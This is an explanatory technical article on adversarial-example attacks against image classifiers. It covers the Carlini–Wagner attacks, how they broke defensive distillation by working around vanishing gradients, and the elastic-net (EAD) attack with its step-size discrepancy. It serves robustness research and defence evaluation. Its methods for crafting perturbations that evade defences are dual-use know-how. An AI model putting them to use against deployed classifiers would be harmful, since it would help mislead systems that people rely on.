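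The best-known earlier L0 attack, the saliency-map attack (JSMA) of Papernot and colleagues, works in the opposite direction. It starts from an unchanged image and changes pixels greedily, at each step choosing the pair that most shifts the classification toward the target class. On ImageNet, this would mean comparing about 2³⁶ pairs per step.

### Making the largest change small

The L∞ norm has a nonzero slope only for the pixel with the largest change. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499. Gradient descent on this norm shrinks the first change but does nothing to limit the second, which can grow. The second may then become the largest, and the search alternates between the two without making progress.

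Carlini and Wagner replace the distance term with a penalty on every change that exceeds a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack succeeds with all changes below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the current solution. It stops when it can no longer get below the threshold. In the two-pixel example, the smallest successful L∞ perturbation changes both pixels by 0.15, since 3 × 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.6. After 18 reductions, τ is 0.1501, just above this minimum. The next reduction lowers τ to 0.135, where the attack can't succeed.

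The smallest perturbation in the example is different for each norm:

| Norm minimised | Perturbation | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | (0.2, 0) | 1 | 0.200 | 0.20 |
| L2 | (0.18, 0.06) | 2 | 0.190 | 0.18 |
| L∞ | (0.15, 0.15) | 2 | 0.212 | 0.15 |

The elastic-net attack adds an L1 penalty to the L2 objective, which also favours solutions with few changed pixels.

### Results on undefended networks

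Carlini and Wagner tested the attacks on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using small convolutional networks with 99.5% and 80% accuracy respectively. They also tested them on 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3 classified correctly. The table shows the mean perturbation size for a random target class. Success rates are at least 99% unless the table shows otherwise.

| Norm | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
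|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carlini–Wagner | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| L0 | JSMA, better of two versions | 45 | 58 | too slow to run |
| L2 | Carlini–Wagner | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| L∞ | Carlini–Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| L∞ | Iterative FGSM | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 |
| L∞ | FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |

The three new attacks succeeded on every image, even against the hardest target class. The L0 attack showed the clearest gain, changing about a third as many pixels as JSMA on MNIST and less than a quarter as many on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it changed 410 pixels, which is 0.5% of the image, compared with 16 pixels, or 2%, on MNIST.

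In L∞, the new attack's gain over iterative FGSM was small and not universal. With the easiest target on CIFAR-10, the new attack needed a change of 0.0092 and iterative FGSM needed only 0.0078, although the paper says that its attacks found closer adversarial examples on every norm and dataset. The paper also says that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel can give an ImageNet picture any desired label. That changes each pixel by one brightness level, or 0.004, which is the mean change needed for the easiest target. A random target needed about one and a half levels on average, so the statement cannot hold for every image and label.

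Carlini and Wagner also applied their attacks to a completely black image, targeting each digit in turn. When Papernot and colleagues had done this with JSMA, some of the resulting pictures looked like the target digit, but none did with the new attacks.

DeepFool, the main earlier L2 attack, is untargeted, so a fair comparison uses the Carlini–Wagner attack's results for the easiest target class. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner report a mean L2 distance of 0.17 for their attack and 0.85 for DeepFool. Both means probably include the fifth of the images that the network already misclassified, which need no change. Without those images, the 0.17 would be about 0.21.

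The fivefold gap did not reappear when Rony and colleagues trained networks with the same design and ran both attacks again:

| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner, original test | DeepFool, original test | Carlini–Wagner, repeat | DeepFool, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 | 1.40 | 1.97 (75% success) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.38 (98.5% success) |

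The Carlini–Wagner results are similar in both tests of the small networks, but DeepFool did far better on CIFAR-10 the second time. On ImageNet, DeepFool found smaller perturbations than the Carlini–Wagner attack. The gap between the attacks seems to depend on the network. On a larger, undefended CIFAR-10 network, Rony and colleagues measured perturbations of 0.13 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.51 for DeepFool. The implementation may matter too, since Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of DeepFool, while Rony and colleagues used one from a public library. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) benchmarked 102 attacks in *Evaluating the Evaluators* and found that the same attack can be near-optimal in one library and very weak in another.

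The Carlini–Wagner attack's most dependable advantage over DeepFool is that it always finds a perturbation that changes the classification. DeepFool failed on a quarter of the MNIST digits, and a tester who used only DeepFool would have counted those digits as robust.

### What the search costs

Carlini and Wagner estimate that their L2 and L∞ attacks are typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and their L0 attack 2 to 10 times slower than an optimised JSMA. They give no exact times because they had parallelised only some of the programs, but they say that no attack took more than a few minutes per image. This delay is a serious obstacle for adversarial training, which needs new examples at every update, but not for an attacker altering a single image.

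Rony and colleagues ran the untargeted L2 attack with nine rounds of up to 10,000 steps each. On CIFAR-10, it computed about 36,000 gradients per image and took half an hour for 1,000 images. On ImageNet, 1,000 images took more than 35 hours.

Most of this time is spent searching for c, and shortening the search makes the attack much less effective. Rony and colleagues limited the attack to 100 steps on MNIST and tuned its settings for the shorter run. Against the hardest target class, it succeeded on 31.7% of the digits with one fixed c, and on 69.9% with four rounds of 25 steps. The full search succeeded on all of them. Their own attack, one of several faster successors, doesn't use c. It succeeded on every digit in 100 steps, with perturbations only 2.5% larger on average than those from the full Carlini–Wagner search.

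### How close it comes to the true minimum

Like measured robust accuracy, the distance an attack finds is only an upper bound on the true value. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers* that this holds for every gradient-based minimum-norm attack. If the attack finds a distance of 1.0 for an image whose true minimum distance is 0.9, a tester with a budget of 0.95 will wrongly count that image as robust.

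On very small networks, researchers can compute the smallest possible perturbation and compare the attack's result with it. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) made this comparison for 50 MNIST digits on two networks, with 50 and 65 hidden units. The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack's perturbations were on average 1.03 times the minimum length on the first network and 1.07 times on the second. About 70% of its results on the first network were close to optimal, but the worst on either network was about 1.45 times the minimum. DeepFool averaged 1.12 and 1.14. Szegedy and colleagues' older search averaged 1.27 and 1.02, which was much worse than the Carlini–Wagner attack on the first network but better on the second.

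Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, ran a similar check on versions of the attack for the L∞ and L1 norms. They used a verification program that either proves that no adversarial example exists within a given distance or returns one, and they repeated this at different distances to narrow down the minimum. The program often ran out of time, even though the network had only 72 hidden units. Where it finished, the attack's L∞ perturbations were on average about 12% larger than necessary. Its L1 perturbations, tested on an adversarially trained copy of the network, were about 6% larger than necessary.

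In many cases the true minimum perturbation was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found. Gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and settled in a local minimum on a more distant part of the boundary. When Carlini, Katz and colleagues first moved the image slightly towards the known minimum, gradient descent found it. Random first steps made little difference, so restarts offer less protection against this error than the original paper suggests. An image with a poor result for one target class often had poor results for others. For one digit on the adversarially trained network, the true L∞ minima were 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's results.

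## How was defensive distillation shown to fail?

Carlini and Wagner used their attacks to test defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) had proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. The older attacks almost never succeeded against this defence, but the new ones always did, because adversarial examples still existed and the defence had only made them hard for the older attacks to find.

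### Training on another network's probabilities

Distillation began as a way to compress a large network into a smaller one. The large network labels the training images with its class probabilities, and the small one learns to reproduce these "soft labels", which carry more information than the correct class alone. For example, if a badly written 7 gets 60% for 7 and 40% for 1, the small network can learn that the two digits look alike.

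Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size. It also changes the softmax function, dividing every logit by a temperature T:

Fᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T), summed over every class j

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher T brings the probabilities closer together. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, at a high temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at temperature T, and keep its probabilities as soft labels.
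3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Use the second network to classify new images, with the temperature set back to 1.

Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to make the network less overconfident and its output smoother around each training image. They also calculated that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the pixels. They expected the trained weights to preserve this low sensitivity at temperature 1, but said this needed further formal analysis.

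Step 4 cannot make the network more robust. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes which one is largest, so the network gives every image the same label at temperature 1 as at temperature T. It therefore has the same adversarial examples at both temperatures, and any real gain in robustness would have to come from the training.

### The original results

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with their own saliency-map attack, JSMA. They took 100 images from each dataset, targeted all nine wrong classes for each image, and let the attack alter up to 112 pixel values. The table gives the attack's success rate at some of the temperatures they tried.

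| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The well-known claim that distillation cut attack success from about 95% to 0.5% comes from the MNIST column. The defence lowered accuracy by no more than 1.37 points on either dataset. Distillation also weakened FGSM, as it had JSMA. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported that FGSM's success rate on MNIST fell from 88.03% to less than 1.5% at T = 100, with a budget of 0.3.

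Papernot and colleagues argued that defensive distillation would not start an arms race. They considered existing attacks approximately optimal against any model and did not see how an attacker could exploit knowing that a network was distilled.

### Why the gradients vanished

Training at temperature T divides the logits by T before the softmax, so the network has to make its logits about T times larger than usual to give confident answers. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at T = 100, an 83-fold increase. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) likewise describes logits that grow in proportion to the training temperature.

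When the temperature returns to 1, the logits stay large. Take the earlier picture of a cat, with logits of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and fox, and suppose that distillation at T = 100 multiplies them by exactly 100:

| Network | Logits | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, T = 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Distilled, T = 100 | 400, 200, 100 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Distilled, T = 1 | 400, 200, 100 | 1 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ | about 10⁻¹³⁰ |

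The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so a computer rounds the last two probabilities to zero. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is the class's probability, with 1 subtracted for the correct class. These slopes are −0.16, 0.11 and 0.04 for the ordinary network, but all three are zero after rounding for the distilled network at temperature 1. The gradient with respect to the pixels is then also zero, so FGSM returns the picture unchanged.

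A targeted attack that lowers the cross-entropy of "dog" has a different problem. If the program calculates dog's probability first, it gets zero, which has no logarithm. The loss is actually 200, the amount by which cat's logit exceeds dog's, and a program that calculates it directly from the logits gets a usable slope.

Papernot and colleagues had seen the vanishing gradients. At T = 100, the mean gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the undistilled network. They concluded that distillation had made the model smoother and that attackers would need larger perturbations. But a flat probability shows only that the network is confident at that point, and the boundary with another class may still be close.

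Carlini and Wagner found that the 2013 search by Szegedy and colleagues failed on distilled networks for this reason. They also found that replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss, which uses logits, was enough to make the search work. Dividing the logits by T before applying softmax also restores the gradients.

### What larger logits do not explain

Papernot and colleagues had tested distillation with the version of JSMA that uses probabilities. That attack fails because of the rounding. The version that uses logits avoids the rounding but also fails.

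Carlini and Wagner trace this second failure to the way JSMA picks pixels. It looks for changes that raise the target's logit and lower the total of all the others, weighting every other class equally. Suppose brightening a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the logit of the least likely class from −100 to −85. This would help the attacker, because the unlikely class's probability would stay practically zero, but JSMA rejects the change because the other logits rise by 15 in total. According to Carlini and Wagner, distillation magnifies this flaw by making the logits larger.

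That explanation seems incomplete. If distillation multiplied every logit by exactly 100, it would multiply all the quantities JSMA compares by the same factor, and the attack would pick the same pixels. The distilled network's logits must also differ from the ordinary network's in their relative sizes or slopes.

A result with FGSM also suggests that the distilled network differs from an ordinary network in more than the size of its logits. If only the size differed, dividing the logits by T should have restored the usual success of FGSM, which uses only the sign of the gradient. Carlini and Wagner report that FGSM still failed after this division, and that they could not explain why.

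Experiments in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) suggest part of the answer. Papernot, McDaniel and others trained an undistilled substitute network on labels from a distilled one, then computed FGSM examples on the substitute. These examples fooled the distilled network at every temperature tested (5, 10 and 100), although FGSM failed when applied to it directly. Harmful one-step perturbations therefore existed, but the distilled network's own gradient did not lead to them. The same happened with the adversarially trained Inception v3, which made more errors on transferred perturbations than on those computed from its own gradient. Neither experiment shows why distillation would leave the gradient pointing in the wrong direction once its size is restored.

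### Breaking the defence directly

Carlini and Wagner first broke the defence with a modified JSMA, in a short July 2016 note, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They divided the logits by T, applied softmax, and used the gradients of the resulting probabilities to choose one pixel at a time. Because the probabilities add up to one, their selection rule amounts to picking the pixel that most increases the target's probability.

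On MNIST networks distilled at T = 100, this attack succeeded 96.4% of the time and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner concede that the comparison is not entirely fair, since they had tuned the attack for distilled networks. But it does show that the 0.45% success rate resulted from the original attack's design.

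In their main paper, published a month later, Carlini and Wagner ran their three new attacks on distilled networks. All three succeeded on every image, even when aiming for the hardest target class. The table compares the mean perturbation sizes for distilled and ordinary networks with a random target class.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
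|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner say that distillation "added almost no value". That fairly describes the MNIST results, where the L2 distance rose by a quarter, but on CIFAR-10 the L2 and L∞ distances rose by about 80%. Even so, the perturbations stayed tiny. An L2 distance of 0.60 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture changes each colour value by less than 3 out of 255.

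Carlini and Wagner also repeated the temperature experiment on MNIST, training networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as in the original study, but the mean distance found by the L2 attack did not depend on the temperature (the correlation was −0.05). The temperature therefore probably did not cause the somewhat larger distances on distilled MNIST networks.

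### Transferring high-confidence examples

In the second test, Carlini and Wagner attacked an ordinary MNIST network and gave the resulting images to a distilled one, without using the distilled network's gradients. An example that barely crosses the ordinary network's boundary may not cross the distilled network's, so they raised the confidence κ.

When the target was distilled at T = 100, the transfer rate reached 100% only at κ = 40, whereas κ of about 20 was enough between two ordinary networks. Distillation thus made transfer harder, but a more confident attack still succeeded. Later transfer tests of the elastic-net attack also used distilled networks.

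A higher κ requires a larger perturbation, so a tester has to check how large the perturbation is. A large enough change may turn the image into an actual picture of the target class. In a later MNIST study, *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) noticed this at L2 distances above 5, where the target digit started to become visible or parts of the original disappeared.

In the same study, Papernot and McDaniel accepted that transfer and optimisation attacks could evade their defence, and they attributed its failure to gradient masking. They proposed a new version that keeps the temperature at 1 and adds a class for suspicious inputs. During training, each image's label gives this class more weight if the first network was uncertain about the image. The new version resisted many small perturbations from FGSM and JSMA, but an optimisation attack could still evade it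 at some settings of κ. They called their evaluation preliminary.

### What Carlini and Wagner asked of later defences

Carlini and Wagner asked anyone who proposes a defence to run both tests:

- Attack the defended model directly with a powerful attack, and establish robustness in the L2 norm in particular. They expected a defence that stops their L2 attack to stop their L0 and L∞ attacks too.
- Construct high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended model, and show that they do not transfer to the defended one.

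The transfer test is most useful when a defence blocks gradients completely, because a direct attack may then fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) states that transfer can defeat any defence that hinders the search for adversarial examples without correcting the model's wrong predictions.

In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, Carlini (2022) says he thinks the choice of gradient descent mattered more to the direct test than the details of the attack. Most researchers at the time were designing elaborate heuristics, which could fool ordinary networks but were very hard to adapt to defended ones. He now thinks his own attack was more complicated than necessary, and that plain gradient descent would have worked well enough.

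The July 2016 note also asked researchers to find out why an attack fails before crediting the defence. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned this advice into automatic checks, and tried them on a distilled MNIST network. They used 100 digits and a budget of 0.5:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 95% |
| Automatically tuned PGD with cross-entropy | 99% |
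| Original evaluation, corrected to use logits | 1% |
| Automatically tuned PGD with a loss based on logit differences | 0% |

The second row shows that a newer attack can fail just as badly if it uses the wrong loss. One of the checks looks for gradients that are zero or impossible to compute, and it flagged both failed attacks. Another removes the limit on the perturbation. Adversarial examples certainly exist then, because an attacker could replace the image with a picture of a different digit, yet both attacks failed on all ten images checked.

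Simple reasoning about the budget would also have shown that the 95% and 99% scores were too high. If every pixel can change by up to 0.5, an attacker can turn any digit into the same uniform grey square. The network can give that square only one label, which is wrong for about nine digits in ten, so robust accuracy cannot be much above 10%.

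## How does the elastic-net attack differ?

The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack spreads its perturbation thinly over many pixels, because squaring the changes penalises one large change more than several small ones. In *EAD*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) altered the distance term so that the attack favours fewer, larger changes. Their elastic-net attack finds perturbations with a much smaller L1 norm but usually larger L2 and L∞ norms.

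### Adding an L1 penalty

For an image x and a target class t, the attack solves:

minimise c · f(x + δ, t) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

Here f is Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, c is its weight, and β is the weight on the L1 norm. When β = 0, the L1 term disappears, which leaves the Carlini–Wagner L2 objective. Statisticians call the sum of an L1 and a squared L2 penalty an elastic net, and use it to select relevant variables from many candidates.

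The L1 penalty leaves many pixels unchanged because its slope does not shrink near zero. The squared penalty δᵢ² has a slope of 2δᵢ, so the first tiny change to a pixel adds almost nothing to the penalty, and every pixel with some influence on the margin loss gets at least a small change. The L1 term β|δᵢ| grows by β per unit of change from the start, so a pixel keeps its original value unless changing it lowers c · f by more than β per unit.

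In the earlier two-pixel example, where the first pixel has three times the influence of the second, the best perturbation changes with β as follows:

| β | Smallest c that works | Perturbation | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | (0.18, 0.06) | 0.24 | 0.190 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | (0.19, 0.03) | 0.22 | 0.192 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | (0.2, 0) | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.47 | (0.2, 0) | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.20 |

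When β is 0.2 or more, the optimal solution leaves the second pixel unchanged. This solution also changes the fewest pixels possible, but the elastic-net attack doesn't guarantee that in general, because the L1 norm measures the total size of the changes, not their number.

### Shrinking small changes to zero

Carlini and Wagner keep pixels valid by writing each one as a tanh function of a new variable, which they adjust with the Adam optimiser. This method works poorly with the L1 penalty, whose slope jumps from −β to β where a pixel's change is zero. An optimiser that follows slopes steps back and forth across that point without landing on it. Chen and colleagues instead use the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), which handles the L1 penalty in a separate step that can set a change to exactly zero. The simple formula for that step works on the pixels themselves, not on tanh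 variables.

The attack starts from the original image and uses a step size α:

1. Compute the gradient of c · f + ‖δ‖₂², leaving out the L1 penalty, and move each pixel by α times its gradient in the direction that lowers this sum.
2. If a pixel now differs from its original value by β or less, restore the original value. Otherwise, move the pixel back towards the original by β.
3. Clip every pixel to the range from 0 to 1.
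4. Add momentum by moving a little further in the direction of the latest change, and compute the next gradient at that point.
5. Repeat for 1,000 steps, keeping track of the clipped images that the model assigns to the target class.
6. Adjust c and start again, for nine rounds in total, as in the Carlini–Wagner search.
7. Return the successful image with the smallest L1 distance or the smallest elastic-net distance, β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂².

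The momentum in step 4 turns ISTA into its faster version, FISTA. If xₖ is the clipped image after k steps, the next gradient comes from the point

yₖ₊₁ = xₖ₊₁ + k/(k + 3) · (xₖ₊₁ − xₖ)

The factor k/(k + 3) starts at zero, reaches one half at k = 3 and approaches 1 as k grows. FISTA's proven speed applies to convex problems, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, so that speed is not guaranteed for a neural network.

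In the two-pixel example with α = 0.01, β = 0.001 and c = 0.2, the first gradient step raises the pixels by 0.006 and 0.002, and shrinkage reduces these changes to 0.005 and 0.001. With β = 0.002, shrinkage would return the second pixel to its original value. But according to the table above, that should happen only when β is at least 0.2, which is 100 times larger.

### The β in the program is not the β in the objective

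The mismatch comes from the amount of shrinkage. Let v be a pixel's total change after the gradient step. The textbook method picks the new change d that minimises

β|d| + (d − v)²/(2α)

For a positive d, the slope of this expression is β + (d − v)/α, which is zero at d = v − αβ. The same reasoning applies to negative d, and if the absolute value of v is at most αβ, the best d is zero. The correct shrinkage is therefore the step size times β, as in Davenport's lecture notes (2021). Parikh and Boyd's *Proximal Algorithms* also divides the squared term by twice the step size. Chen and colleagues cite Parikh and Boyd, but the proof in the supplement to the EAD paper divides by 2 alone and so gets a shrinkage of β. This is correct only when the step size is 1, and the step size in EAD starts at 0.01.

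Sharma's released code for the attack (2017), which is part of the *Adversarial Survey* code collection, also subtracts β without multiplying it by the step size. So do two later versions, one in the torchattacks library and one by Araujo (2019), in *ead.py*.

The attack still works, but with a different penalty. It comes to rest where the gradient step and the shrinkage cancel, which happens when α times the slope equals β. The L1 norm therefore has a weight of β/α in practice. Sharma's program also lowers the step size to zero over each round, so this weight keeps rising. With the default β of 0.001, it develops as follows:

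| Share of steps completed | Step size α | Weight of the L1 norm, β/α |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.0071 | 0.14 |
| 75% | 0.005 | 0.2 |
| 99% | 0.001 | 1 |

In the two-pixel example, the default setting first pulls the search towards (0.19, 0.03) and, after three-quarters of the steps, towards (0.2, 0). Near the end, the gradient steps may become too small to counter the shrinkage, letting the image drift back towards the original, but the attack keeps the best successful image from any step.

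A weight of 0.1 explains why such a small β has a visible effect. On MNIST, the attack's perturbations have an L1 norm of about 17 and a squared L2 norm of about 4. A weight of 0.001, the literal value of β, would add only about 0.02 to the distance, while a weight of 0.1 adds about 1.7.

It also means that β values are comparable only between runs with the same step sizes. Torchattacks uses a default β of 0.001 and Araujo uses 0.01, both with an initial step size of 0.01, so Araujo's penalty is ten times heavier. Lowering the initial step size to 0.001, as an example command in *Adversarial Survey* does, also makes the penalty ten times heavier if β stays the same.

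When choosing the output in step 7, by contrast, the programs use β at its stated value. With β = 0.001, the elastic-net rule selects almost entirely by L2 distance: reducing the L1 norm by 10 counts the same as reducing the L2 norm from 2 to 1.9975. The L1 rule can instead pick an image from late in the run, when the penalty has more weight.

### How badly does the tanh method do?

Chen and colleagues compared their algorithm, EAD, with the tanh method at several values of β. The table gives the mean L1 distance for a random target class, using the elastic-net rule to choose EAD's output.

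| β | MNIST, tanh | MNIST, EAD | CIFAR-10, tanh | CIFAR-10, EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.5 | 22.6 | 13.6 | 13.4 |
| 0.0001 | 23.1 | 21.0 | 13.6 | 10.4 |
| 0.001 | 22.4 | 17.4 | 13.4 | 8.2 |
| 0.01 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 11.5 | 8.1 |

Chen and colleagues concluded that β hardly affects the tanh method. But the tanh method uses β as written in the objective, while EAD's real penalty is at least 100 times heavier. A fairer comparison sets the tanh method at 0.01 against EAD at 0.0001, where EAD's penalty also starts at 0.01. The tanh method then gets 22.3 to EAD's 21.0 on MNIST, and 11.5 to 10.4 on CIFAR-10. EAD keeps a small advantage, part of which may come from the rise in its penalty during the run. The weight of the penalty, rather than the tanh variable, probably explains most of the difference that Chen and colleagues found.

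At β = 0, the elastic-net attack (EAD) and the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack minimise the same objective and differ only in how they search. Their L2 distances were nearly equal for a random target, but for the hardest target on MNIST, EAD's distance was about 5% smaller (2.51 against 2.64).

### Smaller perturbations, but no more successes

For the main comparison, Chen and colleagues attacked networks designed by Carlini and Wagner, using 1,000 correctly classified images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they attacked Inception v3 using 100 images and nine wrong classes as targets. In one example, EAD altered a photograph of an ostrich so that the network labelled it "safe", "shoe shop" or "vacuum".

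They set β to 0.001 and κ to zero, and compared EAD with Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack and with one-step and ten-step gradient attacks in L1, L2 and L∞ versions. For each image, they ran the gradient attacks with up to 1,000 budgets and kept the smallest budget that worked. The ten-step attacks could therefore use up to 10,000 gradient computations per image, compared with 9,000 for EAD and Carlini–Wagner.

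Each cell below gives the mean L1, L2 and L∞ distances, in that order, for a random target class.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 22.5 / 1.97 / 0.51 | 13.6 / 0.39 / 0.044 | 232 / 0.71 / 0.03 |
| Ten-step gradient, L1 | 32.9 / 2.61 / 0.59 | 17.5 / 0.50 / 0.055 | 526 / 1.61 / 0.05 |
| Ten-step gradient, L2 | 30.3 / 2.41 / 0.56 | 17.1 / 0.49 / 0.054 | 774 / 2.36 / 0.09 |
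| Ten-step gradient, L∞ | 71.4 / 3.47 / 0.23 | 33.3 / 0.68 / 0.018 | 864 / 2.08 / 0.01 |
| EAD, elastic-net rule | 17.4 / 2.00 / 0.59 | 8.2 / 0.50 / 0.097 | 69 / 1.56 / 0.24 |
| EAD, L1 rule | 14.1 / 2.21 / 0.77 | 6.1 / 0.61 / 0.170 | 41 / 1.60 / 0.29 |

Every attack in the table succeeded on every image, except the L1 gradient attack on ImageNet, which succeeded 77% of the time. The one-step attacks succeeded only 35–52% of the time on the two small datasets and 1–3% on ImageNet. EAD's only advantage over Carlini–Wagner on these undefended networks was therefore that its perturbations were smaller in the L1 norm. With the L1 rule, they were 37% smaller on MNIST, 55% smaller on CIFAR-10 and 82% smaller on ImageNet.

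EAD's perturbations are also much more concentrated than Carlini–Wagner's. Chen and colleagues do not report how many pixels changed, but the L1 and L2 norms give a rough estimate. A perturbation spread evenly over n colour values has an L1 norm √n times its L2 norm, so squaring the ratio gives an effective number of changed values. On ImageNet, this is about 108,000 of the 268,203 values for Carlini–Wagner and about 650 for EAD with the L1 rule. On MNIST, the numbers are about 130 and 41.

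The L1 rule's effect on the other distances varied widely between datasets. On MNIST, it raised the L2 distance by 12%. On ImageNet, it more than doubled the L2 distance and increased the L∞ distance, the largest change to any value, about tenfold. An L∞ distance of 0.29 is about 75 brightness levels out of 255. Chen and colleagues describe the altered CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures as visually indistinguishable from the originals, but they did not test this with human viewers.

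Chen and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, with the L1 gradient attack. The elastic-net rule cuts the L1 distance by 47%, 53% and 87% relative to that attack on the three datasets. But the L1 gradient attack is a weak baseline. It divides the gradient by its L1 norm, which changes the length of each step but not its direction, so it spreads the change over as many pixels as the L2 version does. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, its L1 distances were even larger than those of the L2 version. Chen and colleagues left out Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, which also changes few pixels and would have been a harder test.

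*AttackBench* (2024) makes a similar criticism of the whole field, that each new attack beats its predecessors in its own set-up. Researchers have since developed attacks specifically for the L1 norm. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses three of them, APGD-L1, SLIDE and FMN-L1. Scionis and colleagues count APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, among the best attacks for L1.

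### Choosing β and the output rule

Raising β exchanges L2 and L∞ distance for L1 distance. The MNIST results for a random target show the exchange under both output rules, again as L1, L2 and L∞ distances:

| β | Elastic-net rule | L1 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 22.6 / 1.98 / 0.52 | 21.8 / 1.97 / 0.53 |
| 0.0001 | 21.0 / 1.95 / 0.52 | 18.7 / 1.98 / 0.57 |
| 0.001 | 17.4 / 2.00 / 0.59 | 14.1 / 2.21 / 0.77 |
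| 0.01 | 13.6 / 2.40 / 0.85 | 11.7 / 2.68 / 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 13.4 / 2.71 / 0.92 | 11.6 / 2.87 / 0.99 |

Chen and colleagues chose β = 0.001 because it greatly reduced the L1 distance while keeping the L2 and L∞ distances comparable to those at β = 0. This description fits the elastic-net rule's results on MNIST well, but on CIFAR-10 the same setting more than doubled the L∞ distance, from 0.045 to 0.097.

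Raising β reduces the L1 distance only up to a point. On CIFAR-10 with the L1 rule, the distance fell to 5.2 at β = 0.005 and then rose to 6.6 at 0.05. If the attack always found the best solution, a heavier L1 penalty could never produce a larger L1 distance, so the search must have been getting worse. Chen and colleagues attribute this to excessive shrinking. At β = 0.05, each step cancels any change of up to 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels, so a pixel can leave its original value only if a single gradient step moves it further than that.

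The instructions for the official code, IBM's *EAD-Attack*, suggest fixing c at a large value and running a single round to save time on the search for c. Since a needlessly large c tends to give larger perturbations, this is better for a quick check than for measuring distance.

### Distilled networks and transfer

EAD also broke defensive distillation, which Chen and colleagues tested at temperatures from 1 to 100 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For a random target class, EAD succeeded on every image and Carlini–Wagner on at least 99.9%, so EAD's advantage was again only a smaller L1 distance. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack's mean L2 distance rose from 0.36 at T = 1 to 0.56 at T = 50 and 0.61 at T = 100, whereas Carlini and Wagner had found that temperature made no difference to the distance on MNIST.

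Chen and colleagues found a gain in success only when they transferred examples from an undefended MNIST network to one distilled at T = 100. The table shows how often the distilled network also gave the target class for several values of the confidence κ, with the mean L2 distance of the successful examples in brackets.

| κ | Carlini–Wagner | EAD, elastic-net rule | EAD, L1 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
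| 0 | 1.1% (1.0) | 0.6% (0.8) | 0.5% (1.6) |
| 20 | 44.4% (3.3) | 37.0% (3.0) | 39.4% (3.2) |
| 30 | 78.1% (4.2) | 76.3% (3.9) | 76.9% (4.2) |
| 40 | 87.4% (5.0) | 95.2% (4.8) | 96.3% (4.9) |
| 50 | 80.6% (5.6) | 98.6% (5.8) | 98.1% (5.9) |
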